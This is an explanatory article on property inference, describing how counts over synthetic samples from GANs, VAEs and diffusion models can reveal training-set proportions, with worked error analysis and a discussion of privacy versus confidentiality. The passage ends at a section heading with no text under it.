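# How samples from diffusion models and GANs reveal statistics of their training data

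## Generative models, synthetic data and the statistics of a training set

A generative model is a neural network that learns from a training set of examples and produces new examples of the same kind. The examples can be photographs, customer records or anything else that can be represented as numbers, and the output is called synthetic data. Training adjusts the model to imitate the training set as a whole, so the composition of the output tends to resemble that of the training set. Synthetic data can therefore reveal facts about a training set even when no synthetic record matches a real one.

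Suppose a bank trains such a model on its customer file and publishes a table of synthetic customers. A rival could then count how many of them have a credit score under 600. Hu and Pang (2023), in *PriSampler*, did this count on Churn, a table of 10,000 bank customers, and found that 30.19% of the real customers and 29.42% of the synthetic ones had a score under 600. Scores that low are below average and indicate a risk of default, so the figure partly describes the bank's risk profile, and a competitor could use such statistics to target its advertising. The count reveals a training proportion, which is the share of training examples that have a given property, without exposing any individual customer. Researchers call inferring such proportions property inference, which the next section defines exactly.

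### Why organisations share synthetic data, and in what form

Accurate machine learning needs a lot of data, and organisations in finance, employment and healthcare often struggle to collect enough of it. The obvious remedy is to share private records between institutions, but this is hard to justify. *Exploring Privacy and Fairness Risks in Sharing Diffusion Models* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative that many researchers now propose, in which the data owner trains a generative model on its private records and lets a partner use the model to generate synthetic records for training a classifier. The partner gets a better classifier, the owner may earn some income, and the real records stay with the owner.

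Synthetic records are useful to the partner only if they cover the original data well, but the better they cover it, the more a simple count of them reveals about it. Luo and colleagues' attack relies on this coverage, which is also what makes diffusion models attractive for data sharing.

A model's owner can give outsiders a fixed file of samples, query access to the model, or its weights. With a file, the owner decides how many samples to publish and can inspect them or remove some before release. Query access, typically through an online service, lets an outsider keep drawing new samples as long as their budget allows. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, distinguish full black-box access, where the observer receives random samples and controls nothing, from partial black-box access, where the observer also picks the latent code, the random vector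 that the model turns into a sample. In a text-to-image service, the user's prompt steers the content, so the mix of images returned depends on the prompts as well as on the training set.

Anyone who has a model's weights, the learned numbers inside the network, can sample without limit and examine the model's internals, as is normal with openly published models. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls this white-box access. It adds an intermediate "gray-box" case for diffusion models, in which an attacker obtains the half-finished images from each step of generation but not the weights.

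### GANs, VAEs and diffusion models

All three families are trained to bring a model's distribution close to the data distribution, $p_{\text{data}}$, which in theory is the population the examples were drawn from. Training only has access to the examples, so it replaces each average over $p_{\text{data}}$ with an average over them, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out for likelihood training. If 30% of a bank's customers have low scores, compared with 20% of the country, a model trained on the bank's data is fitted towards 30%. Its samples can therefore carry information about that particular dataset as well as the wider population.

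**Generative adversarial networks (GANs).** Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$, drawn from a simple random distribution $p_z$, into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ receives an example and outputs the probability that it is real. The objective is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log D(x)\big]}_{\text{real examples}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]}_{\text{generated samples}},$$

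where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The discriminator adjusts its weights to raise this quantity, the generator to lower it, and training alternates between them. Sampling afterwards is quick: draw a latent code and run the generator once. The discriminator is no longer needed.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$, where $p_g$ is the generator's distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues substitute this into the objective and obtain $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The ideal GAN therefore reproduces the proportions of the data as well as its look. For example, if 30% of the training faces are men and an otherwise perfect generator produces 40% men, the best discriminator gives every male face a score of 0.3/(0.3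 + 0.4), or 0.43, and every female face 0.54. The generator can then improve by producing fewer men, but the incentive is weak, because the error raises the objective by only about 0.011 out of a possible 1.39. Even producing no men at all would raise it by only 0.23.

The proof also assumes that the generator has unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, neither of which holds in real training. Goodfellow and colleagues already warned that a generator trained too long without updating the discriminator can map many latent codes to the same output.

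**Variational autoencoders (VAEs).** The VAE of Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, also has two networks, but they cooperate. An encoder $q_\phi(z|x)$ maps an example $x$ to a range of plausible latent codes, and a decoder $p_\theta(x|z)$ maps a code back to an example. Training adjusts the weights $\phi$ and $\theta$ to maximise the right-hand side of

$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\phi(z|x)}[\log p_\theta(x|z)] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

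The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is another measure of difference that keeps the codes close to a simple distribution $p(z)$, usually a bell curve in many dimensions. To sample, one draws a code from $p(z)$ and runs the decoder on it.

The left-hand side is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a real example. Raising its average over the data is equivalent to lowering the KL divergence from the data to the model. This divergence is about 0.022 for the generator with 40% men, but it would be infinite for a model that gave zero probability to men, because the training set contains some. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* calls the resulting tendency mode covering. The tendency is weaker in a VAE for two reasons. First, training raises only a lower bound on the likelihood, and the gap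 between the bound and the likelihood varies with the quality of the encoder. Second, when different examples share overlapping codes, a decoder with the usual bell-curve output does best by averaging them, which causes the well-known blur in VAE images. If the decoder averages a face with glasses and one without, the result is hard to count as either.

**Diffusion models.** These learn to remove noise. The version by Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, known as DDPM, takes a training image $x_0$, picks a step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$ (1,000 in their experiments), and mixes the image with random noise $\epsilon$. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ sees the mixture and the step number and has to predict the noise:

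$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\Big[\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\big)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so almost nothing of the image remains at late steps. Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise and removing a little at each of 1,000 steps, which makes sampling far slower than with a GAN. *Spatio-temporal Latent Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Reduced-order Modeling* (2026) trains with the formula and describes it as widely used.

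The proportions of the training set affect what a diffusion model learns from its denoising loss. Many training images could have produced a given heavily noised input, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is an average over all of them, in which common kinds of image weigh more than rare ones. The loss is also a reweighted version of a bound on likelihood like the VAE's. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Ho and colleagues got much better images from the simplified loss than from the true bound, but a slightly worse likelihood (at most 3.75 bits per colour value, against 3.70). There are therefore good reasons to expect a diffusion model to match the training proportions, but no guarantee that it will, so how closely it does so has to be measured.

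Score-based models, which are related to DDPM, learn the direction in which a noisy image should move to become more probable. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) treats this account and the DDPM account as complementary. The variants that Hu and Pang test differ in how they add noise. "Variance preserving" models (DDPM and VPSDE) weaken the image as the noise grows, while "variance exploding" models (SMLD and VESDE) add increasing noise and keep the image at constant strength. A trained network can also be used with different samplers, the procedures that carry out the denoising. Some samplers add fresh randomness at each step, and others follow a fixed path from the initial noise.

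### Tables with numbers and categories

A row in a customer table mixes numbers, such as age, with categories, such as country. Networks handle numbers easily, but categories have no natural order or size. The usual remedy is one-hot coding, which gives each possible value its own slot and puts a 1 in the slot that applies and a 0 in the rest. This makes rows long. In Zhou and colleagues' census experiment, 41 columns became a vector of 503 numbers.

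They used TGAN, a GAN for tables. It models each numeric column as a mixture of several Gaussians and records which Gaussian a value belongs to and where it falls within it, so that a column with two or three separate peaks keeps them. It encodes categories as ones and zeros with a little noise added, because the discriminator could otherwise identify synthetic rows by their lack of exact zeros. TabDDPM, the diffusion model in the bank example, adds Gaussian noise to numeric columns, as image diffusion models do to images. For category columns it uses multinomial diffusion, which randomly switches values from one category to another. Hu and Pang describe its training loss as the loss for the numeric columns plus the average loss across the category columns, so in a table with ten category columns, each one's loss is weighted by a tenth.

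A property is also easier to measure in generated tables than in generated images, because it usually has its own column. With images, someone has to label each one first, for example by deciding whether a face is male.

### The datasets that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of public datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Size | Properties that researchers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Photographs of celebrity faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels | 202,599 images | Male, young, smiling, wearing eyeglasses |
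| AFAD | Asian faces with age and gender | Over 160,000 images | Male, aged 18 to 20 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 70,000 images | The digit 0 |
| Adult | People in the 1994 US census database, 14 columns | 48,842 rows | Male, Black, divorced, under 30 |

In image experiments, researchers usually train on subsets of a dataset, chosen so that they know the true proportion of examples with a given property and can vary it. Zhou and colleagues built training sets in which 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% of examples had the property. Hu and Pang took sets of 1,000 and 50,000 faces from CelebA, with between 10% and 50% men. Some of these choices simplify the task. The AFAD age experiment keeps only people aged 18 to 20 and people in their thirties, and the MNIST experiment on the share of 0s keeps only 0s and 1s. A real photo collection or archive would also contain the omitted ages and digits.

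US Census Income, which Zhou and colleagues used for their tabular test, is easy to confuse with the Adult table. It has 299,285 rows and 41 columns, and the property of interest is an income above $50,000.

### FID, coverage and mode collapse

Papers on image generators nearly always report the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. They pass the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and collect the activity of one of its last layers. Each set of images then yields an average vector and a covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. With $m$ and $C$ for the generated images and $m_w$ and $C_w$ for the real ones,

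$$\text{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\big),$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. On CelebA the score rose steadily as they added blur, noise, black rectangles or unrelated pictures to the faces.

FID is not very sensitive to errors in proportions. If a model draws perfect images of men and women but in the wrong ratio, FID's first term grows with the square of the error, so a gap of five percentage points adds only 0.0025 times the squared distance between the average man and the average woman. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) argue more broadly, in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, that a single compound score cannot show whether a poor result comes from unrealistic images or too little variety.

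Coverage is how fully, and in what proportions, a model's output spans the kinds of example in its training data. Its worst failure is mode collapse. A mode is a peak in the data distribution, roughly one kind of example. Heusel and colleagues describe how a collapsing GAN concentrates its probability on a few modes, so each sample may look fine even though most of the variety is missing. A count over such samples would reflect the collapse more than the training set.

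Another metric, Coverage, from *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020), draws a ball around each real example, wide enough to reach its $k$-th nearest real neighbour, and reports the share of balls that contain at least one generated sample. Because one sample is enough to cover a ball, the metric has a serious weakness for comparing proportions. If half the training faces are men and only 5% of the generated ones are, 50,000 samples still include 2,500 men, which may be enough to cover most of the balls around male faces and produce a high score. Salvy and colleagues respond with Clipped Coverage, which counts the samples in each ball up to a cap of $k$ and rescales the total, so that 0.8 means coverage as good as that of a file with 80% good samples and 20% bad ones. It can detect under-representation that Coverage misses, but it still gives a single score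 for the whole dataset rather than one for each named property. Computing any of these scores also requires the real examples, which an outsider with only a file of samples does not have.

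## What it means for samples to reveal a dataset statistic

Property inference means working out a training proportion, or some other statistic of a whole training set, from a trained model or its output. *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013) introduced the idea for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. The paper posed it as a yes-or-no question about the dataset, such as whether it contains equal numbers of men and women.

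To answer it, they built many training sets for which the statement was true and many for which it was false, and trained a classifier on each. They then trained another classifier to tell the two groups of classifiers apart by their parameters, and applied it to a classifier whose training data they had not seen. They used this method to infer the accents of the speakers whose recordings had trained a speech recogniser, and whether an internet traffic classifier had trained on a certain type of traffic. Their training sets were strongly biased, and they conceded that a company would be unlikely to sell classifiers trained on such data.

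### Choosing between two proportions, or estimating one

Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, turned the yes-or-no question into a game of the kind that cryptographers use to define security. One of their examples concerns a company's emails. The trainer and the observer both know the general distribution of emails, $\mathcal{D}$, and two altered versions of it: $\mathcal{G}_0(\mathcal{D})$, in which 80% of emails are negative in tone, and $\mathcal{G}_1(\mathcal{D})$, in which 50% are. The trainer flips a fair coin $b$, draws a training set from $\mathcal{G}_b(\mathcal{D})$, trains a model on it and hands the model over. The observer then makes a guess, $\hat b$, and the observer's advantage is

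$$\text{Adv} = \big|\Pr[\hat b = 1 \mid b = 1] - \Pr[\hat b = 1 \mid b = 0]\big|.$$

If the observer answers "50%" in nine runs out of ten when that is true, and in two out of ten when it is false, the advantage is 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7. Blind guessing has an advantage of 0. A correct guess could be worth money, because an unusual share of negative emails near the end of a financial quarter may mean the company is doing badly. The game is the same with synthetic data, except that the observer gets samples from the model instead of the model itself.

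The game's main limitation, which Suri and Evans acknowledge, is that the observer has to name both candidates in advance. If 65% of the emails are in fact negative, a method that can only answer "80%" or "50%" is of little use. Zhou and colleagues therefore had their observer infer the proportion itself. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, define the target as

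$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $P(x_i)$ is 1 if example $x_i$ has the property and 0 if it does not. This is the training proportion. Estimation is the more general task, since anyone with a good estimate can also choose between two candidates by picking the nearer one. If one of the candidates is zero, the choice becomes existence inference, as *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) points out. The statistic need not be a proportion either. In *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) it can be the average density of the training graphs, meaning how many of the possible links between their nodes exist.

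Suri and Evans also measure a leak by the number of training records an observer would have to draw at random to estimate the proportion equally well. For an estimate with squared error $\omega$, this number is $r(1-r)/\omega$, where $r$ is the training proportion. If $r$ is 40% and the estimate is typically off by 2 percentage points, the leak is equivalent to 0.24/0.0004, or 600 records. Their formula for the two-candidate game is much less reliable. For telling 50% from 52% with 95% accuracy, it gives about 42 records, but standard sampling theory gives about 6,800.

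### How it differs from attacks on individual records

Suppose a hospital trains a generator on the records of 40,000 patients, each with an age, a postcode and an HIV status, and publishes synthetic patients. Anna may or may not be among the 40,000. An observer could try to learn four different things:

| Inference | Question about the hospital's data | Subject of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Was Anna's record in the training set? | Anna |
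| Attribute inference | Given Anna's age and postcode, what is her HIV status? | Anna |
| Extraction | What does some complete training record contain? | The patient it belongs to |
| Property inference | What share of the 40,000 have HIV? | The dataset |

*SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on training data, defines a separate formal game for each of these attacks. A hospital's synthetic patient records could be safe from attacks on individuals and still be open to property inference.

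Huang and colleagues warn that extracting training records from a model and counting them often fails to reveal a dataset statistic, because the extracted records are usually not representative of the whole dataset. If a model memorises the most unusual patients in its training data, for instance, they will make up a larger share of the extracted records than of the dataset.

Inferring a statistic of the dataset can also make it slightly easier to infer whether a particular record was in it. Zhou and colleagues used an inferred proportion to adjust the scores of an existing membership attack on a GAN trained on CelebA. This raised the attack's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, from 0.52 to 0.61, where guessing would score 0.5. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, tried a similar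 adjustment on an image classifier and raised the accuracy of membership inference from 63.1% to 66.9%.

### Training proportion and population proportion

A training proportion is worth inferring only if the observer could not have looked it up. Suppose 40% of a population are men, and someone trains a generator on 40,000 people drawn from it at random. The share of men in such a training set has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/40{,}000}$, or about 0.25 percentage points, so 19 sets in 20 will contain between 39.5% and 40.5% men. If an observer knows how the set was drawn, an estimate from generated samples that is accurate to 2 points adds nothing, because the population figure is already a more precise estimate. An observer who did not know that the set was drawn at random would at least learn that its share of men is not unusual.

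Chance creates larger gaps between a dataset and the distribution it came from when the dataset is small. The standard deviation is 0.9 points for 3,000 people and 4.9 points for 100. *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) distinguishes between protecting a property of one particular dataset and protecting the distribution behind it, and notes that the distinction matters most when the dataset is small or happens to be an unlikely draw. In large datasets, the gap comes mainly from selection, since hospitals do not admit people at random and neither do banks choose borrowers that way.

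Let $r$ be the training proportion, $q$ the observer's best guess from public sources and $\hat r$ the estimate from samples. The samples improve on the public guess only if

$$|\hat r - r| < |q - r|.$$

If 6% of the hospital's patients have HIV, compared with 0.4% of the country's population, an observer learns a great deal even from a rough estimate of 4.5%. The same observer may learn nothing from an estimate of the share of women, even if it is accurate to within one percentage point.

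Salem and colleagues' measure of success includes the same requirement. If an observer guesses correctly with probability $s$, and would have done so with probability $g$ from prior knowledge alone, the advantage is $(s-g)/(1-g)$. Someone who is right 80% of the time without the model and 90% of the time with it has an advantage of 0.5. *QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026), which studies how to release text without revealing a secret proportion, uses the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities in the worst case. Limiting this value to 0.69 means that the release can at most double the observer's chance of guessing correctly.

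In most experiments, researchers create the gap between training set and population artificially. CelebA is about 40% men, but Zhou and colleagues built training sets of 40,000 faces that ranged from 30% to 70% men. Across their five settings, an observer who always answered 40% would be wrong by 14 points on average, and one who always answered 50% would be wrong by 12. A method that estimates the proportion from samples has to do better than both. Setting the proportion by hand is a good test of whether samples follow the training set rather than the population, because an observer can't infer the proportion from the population. These experiments don't show how often real datasets differ that much from public figures.

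### Hard cases

Suppose a statistics office publishes synthetic records based on a national survey, and 51% of them are women. Nobody learns anything from this figure, because people already knew that about half the population is female. Yet an observer who played Suri and Evans's game with 51% and 30% as the candidates might win almost every time, because the coin gives both candidates an even chance even though 30% was implausible from the start. A high advantage is therefore evidence of a disclosure only if both candidates were plausible beforehand.

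Disclosure is clearest when samples reveal what share of one hospital's patients have a disease. Zhang and colleagues use this example to motivate their definition. The hospital may want to hide that share even if everyone knows how common the disease is overall. The example is weaker if the hospital already publishes its case numbers.

**A bank's share of risky borrowers.** Zhou and colleagues' definition also requires that the property be unrelated to the model's purpose. That seems too narrow. If a bank publishes synthetic customer records so that others can build credit-risk models, the share of customers with low credit scores is central to that purpose, yet the bank may still want to hide it. Their other condition, that the owner does not intend to share the information, fits the bank better. It also covers an example from Suri and Evans, in which an outsider infers the racial make-up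 of a lender's past customers from its loan-scoring model.

Synthetic data is often made specifically to reproduce statistics. *tidysynthesis* (2026), which presents software for making synthetic data, defines it as datasets that imitate the statistical properties of a confidential dataset while limiting what anyone can infer about the people in it. Suri and Evans admit that property inference is hard to tell apart from the ordinary purpose of statistical machine learning. If a hospital promises that its synthetic file preserves the shares of each age group and diagnosis, someone who counts diagnoses is using the file as intended. But the promise doesn't cover every other statistic in the file, and the hospital may never have considered that the same records also show what share of its patients work for one local employer.

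### Is it a violation of privacy?

Whether revealing a dataset statistic violates privacy depends on how privacy is defined. *RAPID* (2026) quotes a 1977 definition by the statistician Tore Dalenius, under which a disclosure occurs whenever a published statistic lets someone determine a sensitive value more accurately than they could have without it. *RAPID* adds that this can affect people who were never in the data. For example, if a release shows a strong link between a lifestyle and a disease, an outsider can infer a higher risk for anyone with that lifestyle.

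Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, uses a parable to explain why this is too strict. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, go up. They would have gone up whether or not Mary was in the study, so the harm comes from the finding, not from her participation. The finding may also help her by persuading her to quit. Differential privacy, which Dwork helped to invent, therefore aims to limit only the harms that come from taking part.

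Ten years later the same argument came up in a dispute about the US census. Kenny and colleagues had found that they could predict voters' ethnicity from their names and addresses about as well with differentially private census data as with older census data. They concluded that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that the prediction rests on a relationship between name, place and ethnicity in the population, and changes when a person moves house. In their view, calling such an inference a breach of privacy is "to define science to be a privacy attack".

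Under Dwork's test, property inference on the hospital's data wrongs no patient, because no patient is worse off for having been included. Removing any one of the 40,000 records changes the share with HIV by at most 0.0025 percentage points. Domingo-Ferrer (2025) similarly argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that property inference poses no significant privacy risk because it concerns the dataset in general. He says a leak may embarrass the model's producer but can hardly expose anyone in particular. He makes an exception for data that describe only one or a few people, as when a phone trains a model on its owner's health measurements.

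The exception is probably wider than that. Suppose a specialist clinic trains a generator on its own records, and the samples show that 95% of its patients have HIV. Anyone who has seen Anna go into the clinic can now infer her status with some confidence. Domingo-Ferrer makes the same point about membership inference, where learning that someone is in a dataset reveals their illness if everyone in it is ill. The inference is weaker at lower proportions, but someone who knows only that Anna is a patient at the hospital with 6% would still put her risk at 15 times the national rate. Dwork's test is still satisfied, because Anna's own record barely affects this estimate, but the harm does come from the hospital's decision to publish.

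The comparison with smoking also fails because the disease mix of one hospital is a fact about that hospital, while "smoking causes cancer" is a fact about people in general that any good study could have found and that smokers can act on. The disease mix gives patients no general knowledge that helps them look after themselves, so the benefit that offsets the harm in Mary's case is harder to find here.

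### Trade secrets and harm to groups

The owner of the data has the clearest complaint. Ateniese and colleagues were interested in what makes one company's product better than another's, which a competitor might learn from the make-up of its training set, rather than in privacy leaks. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, give the example of a cloud provider that publishes records of how its computers perform. The mix of server types it owns is a business secret, and no single record reveals it. Zhang and colleagues mention an insurer's numbers of male and female drivers, and a company whose choice of customers would reveal its marketing strategy. Chen (2022), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, treats keeping such facts confidential as separate from protecting the privacy of individual records.

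Liu and colleagues blur that distinction when they write that exposing a dataset's global properties can lead to severe privacy violations, especially where laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect the data. But in their account, the party who does not want the disclosure is the owner of proprietary information, and they do not explain how revealing a proportion taken over thousands of people would violate the privacy of any one of them.

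Harm to groups is more serious, and neither individual privacy nor trade secrecy fully covers it. If people learn that a hospital treats many patients with HIV, the stigma can attach to its other patients and to the neighbourhood it serves, including residents who have never been inside. Those people may have no claim under Dwork's test, since their records were not used, and no trade secret to protect. Whether they are harmed depends on how others use the figure. A health charity might open a clinic, while an insurer might raise premiums in the area.

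Huang and colleagues use "confidentiality" for what property inference threatens and reserve "privacy" for individuals. They note, for example, that a hospital may want to hide that it has many HIV patients because of the stigma, and that a company may have a commercial interest in hiding that it mainly serves people on low incomes. Their benchmark, PropInfer, tests property inference on language models trained on conversations between patients and doctors. They trained models on datasets in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women, then estimated that percentage by counting female patients in text sampled from the models. The average error was between 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points for Llama-3 trained on whole conversations, but between 6 and 24 points when it was trained only on the doctors' replies. The accuracy of a count can therefore depend heavily on which part of the data a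 model learns to generate. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) has since examined defences.

Confidentiality is a better term than privacy for most of the cases here. Revealing a statistic can harm the dataset's owner, and sometimes a group, but calling it a privacy violation would imply that every patient in a large dataset has been wronged.

### The argument from samples to a disclosed secret

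The case for treating a release of synthetic data as a disclosure can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. The generator reproduces the training proportion.
2. An observer can read that proportion off the samples.
3. The observer did not already know it.
4. The owner meant to keep it secret.

Therefore, releasing the samples discloses a secret.

Premise 1 is the one researchers have most often taken for granted. Wang and colleagues describe earlier attacks on GANs and diffusion models as assuming that the output distribution reflects that of the private training data. Neither premise 1 nor premise 2 has to hold exactly, as long as the two errors together leave the observer closer to the truth than the public figure would. The errors can also cancel out. If a generator produces too few men and the observer's software mistakes some women for men, the final count may be right by luck.

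Even a correct estimate is of limited use unless the observer knows roughly how far to trust it. If 45% of the samples are men and generators of that kind are often wrong by 10 points, the observer can conclude only that the training proportion is probably between 35% and 55%. Experiments on models can therefore support premises 1 and 2 by showing how large the errors usually are for different models and properties.

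Premises 3 and 4 depend on what is already public and on what the owner intended, so no experiment on a model can establish them. They also have to be checked separately for each property, because the same file of synthetic patients may disclose a hospital's share of HIV cases but reveal nothing new about its share of women.

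## Estimating a training-set proportion from generated samples

The usual way to infer a training proportion from generated samples is to count. Zhou and colleagues set out three steps: collect samples from the generator, run a property classifier over them, and report the share that the classifier labels as having the property. With samples $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and a classifier $f$ that outputs 1 for "has the property" and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

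$$\hat r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(x_i).$$

If the classifier labels 6,100 of 20,000 generated faces as male, the estimated proportion of male faces in the training set is 30.5%. Hu and Pang use the same estimator on diffusion models, as do Luo and colleagues. The calculation doesn't depend on how the generator works, so it also applies to text from language models, where Huang and colleagues used it to count female patients. Generated graphs and tables usually need no classifier, because an observer can compute the statistic directly.

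The method extends to properties with more than two values. Zhou and colleagues estimated the share of each digit in an MNIST training set and report a cosine similarity of over 0.99 between the real and inferred shares. But estimates can score this high with sizable errors. If each digit made up 10% of the training set, estimates that were all off by 1.4 percentage points would still score 0.99.

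An observer can also count within one class. Luo and colleagues, for instance, estimated the share of men among smiling faces rather than all faces. To get the overall share, the observer averages the class results, weighted by the number of training records in each class, which owners often disclose.

### Finding a classifier

Zhou and colleagues trained small classifier networks on labelled examples from the same dataset as the GAN's training set, excluding the examples used to train the GAN. Their gender classifiers were over 95% accurate and their age classifier about 80%. Hu and Pang started from ResNet-50, a network already trained to classify general photographs, and trained it further on CelebA faces not used to train their diffusion models. Both approaches require labelled images that resemble the private training images, and an outsider may not have any.

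CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, removes this requirement. It was trained on a large collection of captioned images to convert images and text into vectors, with each image's vector close to those of descriptions that fit it. To classify images by a property, the observer writes a description for each option, such as "a photo of a teenager" and "a photo of a middle-aged person", and assigns each image to the closer one. The observer can switch to a new property by writing new descriptions.

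On the AFAD age task, which separates people aged 18 to 20 from people in their thirties, Luo and colleagues found that CLIP was 91% accurate, compared with 80% for a classifier they had trained for the task. The best method they tried that learns from few labels or none, FixMatch, was only 65% accurate at telling men from women in CelebA. CLIP is less reliable on some subjects, including medical images and flower species, so counting tumours in synthetic scans would probably still require labelled scans or a radiologist.

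A more accurate classifier can give a worse estimate of the proportion. Luo and colleagues trained several diffusion models on AFAD subsets in which half the people were young. Switching to CLIP, the more accurate classifier, reduced the error in the estimated proportion from 8.3 to 4.0 percentage points for one model but raised it from 5.5 to 10.7 for another.

### Three sources of error

Let $r$ be the training proportion and $p$ the proportion that the generator would produce over an unlimited number of samples. Let $c$ be the share of those unlimited samples that the classifier would label positive. The total error is then

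$$\hat r - r = \underbrace{(\hat r - c)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(c - p)}_{\text{classifier error}} + \underbrace{(p - r)}_{\text{generator error}}.$$

Suppose 30% of the training faces are men, but only 27% of the generated faces are. The classifier mistakes slightly more women for men than the reverse, so in the long run it would label 29% of generated faces as men. In one batch, it labels 31% as men. The errors from the generator, the classifier and sampling are -3, +2 and +2 points, so the estimate is 1 point too high.

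Drawing more samples reduces only the sampling error, and using a better classifier reduces only the classifier error. The observer can't control the generator error, which varies between model families, and can't measure it without already knowing the training proportion they are trying to infer.

### Why estimates settle after about 500 samples

Sampling error is the easiest to predict. The standard error of a count, which is the typical distance between the estimate and its long-run value, is

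$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{m}}.$$

For a proportion of 30%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 samples, 2.0 with 500, 1.0 with 2,000 and 0.3 with 20,000. Hu and Pang found that their estimates stabilised after about 500 samples, both for a tabular model trained on Adult and for an image model trained on faces of which 30% were men. After that, more samples rarely move the estimate by more than a few points. But the estimate settles at $c$, which can differ from $r$, so a stable estimate can still be wrong.

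Zhou and colleagues varied the number of generated samples from 4 to 65,536. For GANs trained on AFAD faces, half of them men, the average error in the estimated proportion of men fell from 17.8 percentage points with 4 samples to 3.7 with 1,024. The error with 4 samples is close to the 18.75 points expected from chance alone. With 1,024 samples, chance would account for only about 1.2 points, so most of the 3.7-point error must come from the classifier and the generator.

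Luo and colleagues write that 100 samples are enough to infer a proportion accurately, which seems optimistic. At a true share of 50%, about a quarter of estimates from 100 random samples would miss by more than 5 points through sampling error alone. Around 100 samples may be enough for an observer who can choose a GAN's latent codes, but they aren't enough for someone who has only random samples.

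### A bound on the first two errors

Luo and colleagues give a formal limit on sampling and classifier error together. If the classifier mislabels a share $e_d$ of the generated samples, then for any margin $e$,

$$P\big(|\hat r - p| \geq e + e_d\big) \leq 2\exp(-2me^2).$$

The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent values. It limits the chance that the count differs from its long-run value $c$ by $e$ or more. The value $c$ is at most $e_d$ from $p$, even if all the classifier's mistakes go in the same direction. Luo and colleagues assume an unbiased classifier, whose mistakes cancel out on average, but the bound holds without this assumption. With it, $c$ would equal $p$ and the $e_d$ term would be unnecessary.

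The paper's example uses 150 images, a classifier that is 90% accurate ($e_d = 0.1$) and a margin of $e = 0.1$. The bound is $2\exp(-3)$, or 0.0996, so there is a less than 10% chance that the estimate is 20 points or more from the generated proportion. This is a weak guarantee, because an estimate of 45% would be consistent with a generated proportion anywhere from 25% to 65%. The bound is also loose, since Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible proportion. For a proportion of 30%, the actual chance that the proportion in 150 samples is off by 10 points or more is about 1%. Guaranteeing a margin of 2 points with 95% confidence under this bound takes about 4,600 samples, and $e_d$ still has to be added to the margin.

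$e_d$ also depends on the mix of generated images. The AFAD classifier mislabelled 20% of the young faces and 10% of the older ones, so its overall error rate is 11% if a tenth of the faces are young and 19% if nine tenths are.

The bound applies to the generated proportion $p$, not the training proportion $r$. If a generator trained on 30% men produces 45% men, an estimate of 45% satisfies the bound but is 15 points above $r$. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that generator error depends on the model's structure and training settings and that no formula can determine it. In their tests on diffusion models, it tended to be below 5 points.

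### Correcting for a biased classifier

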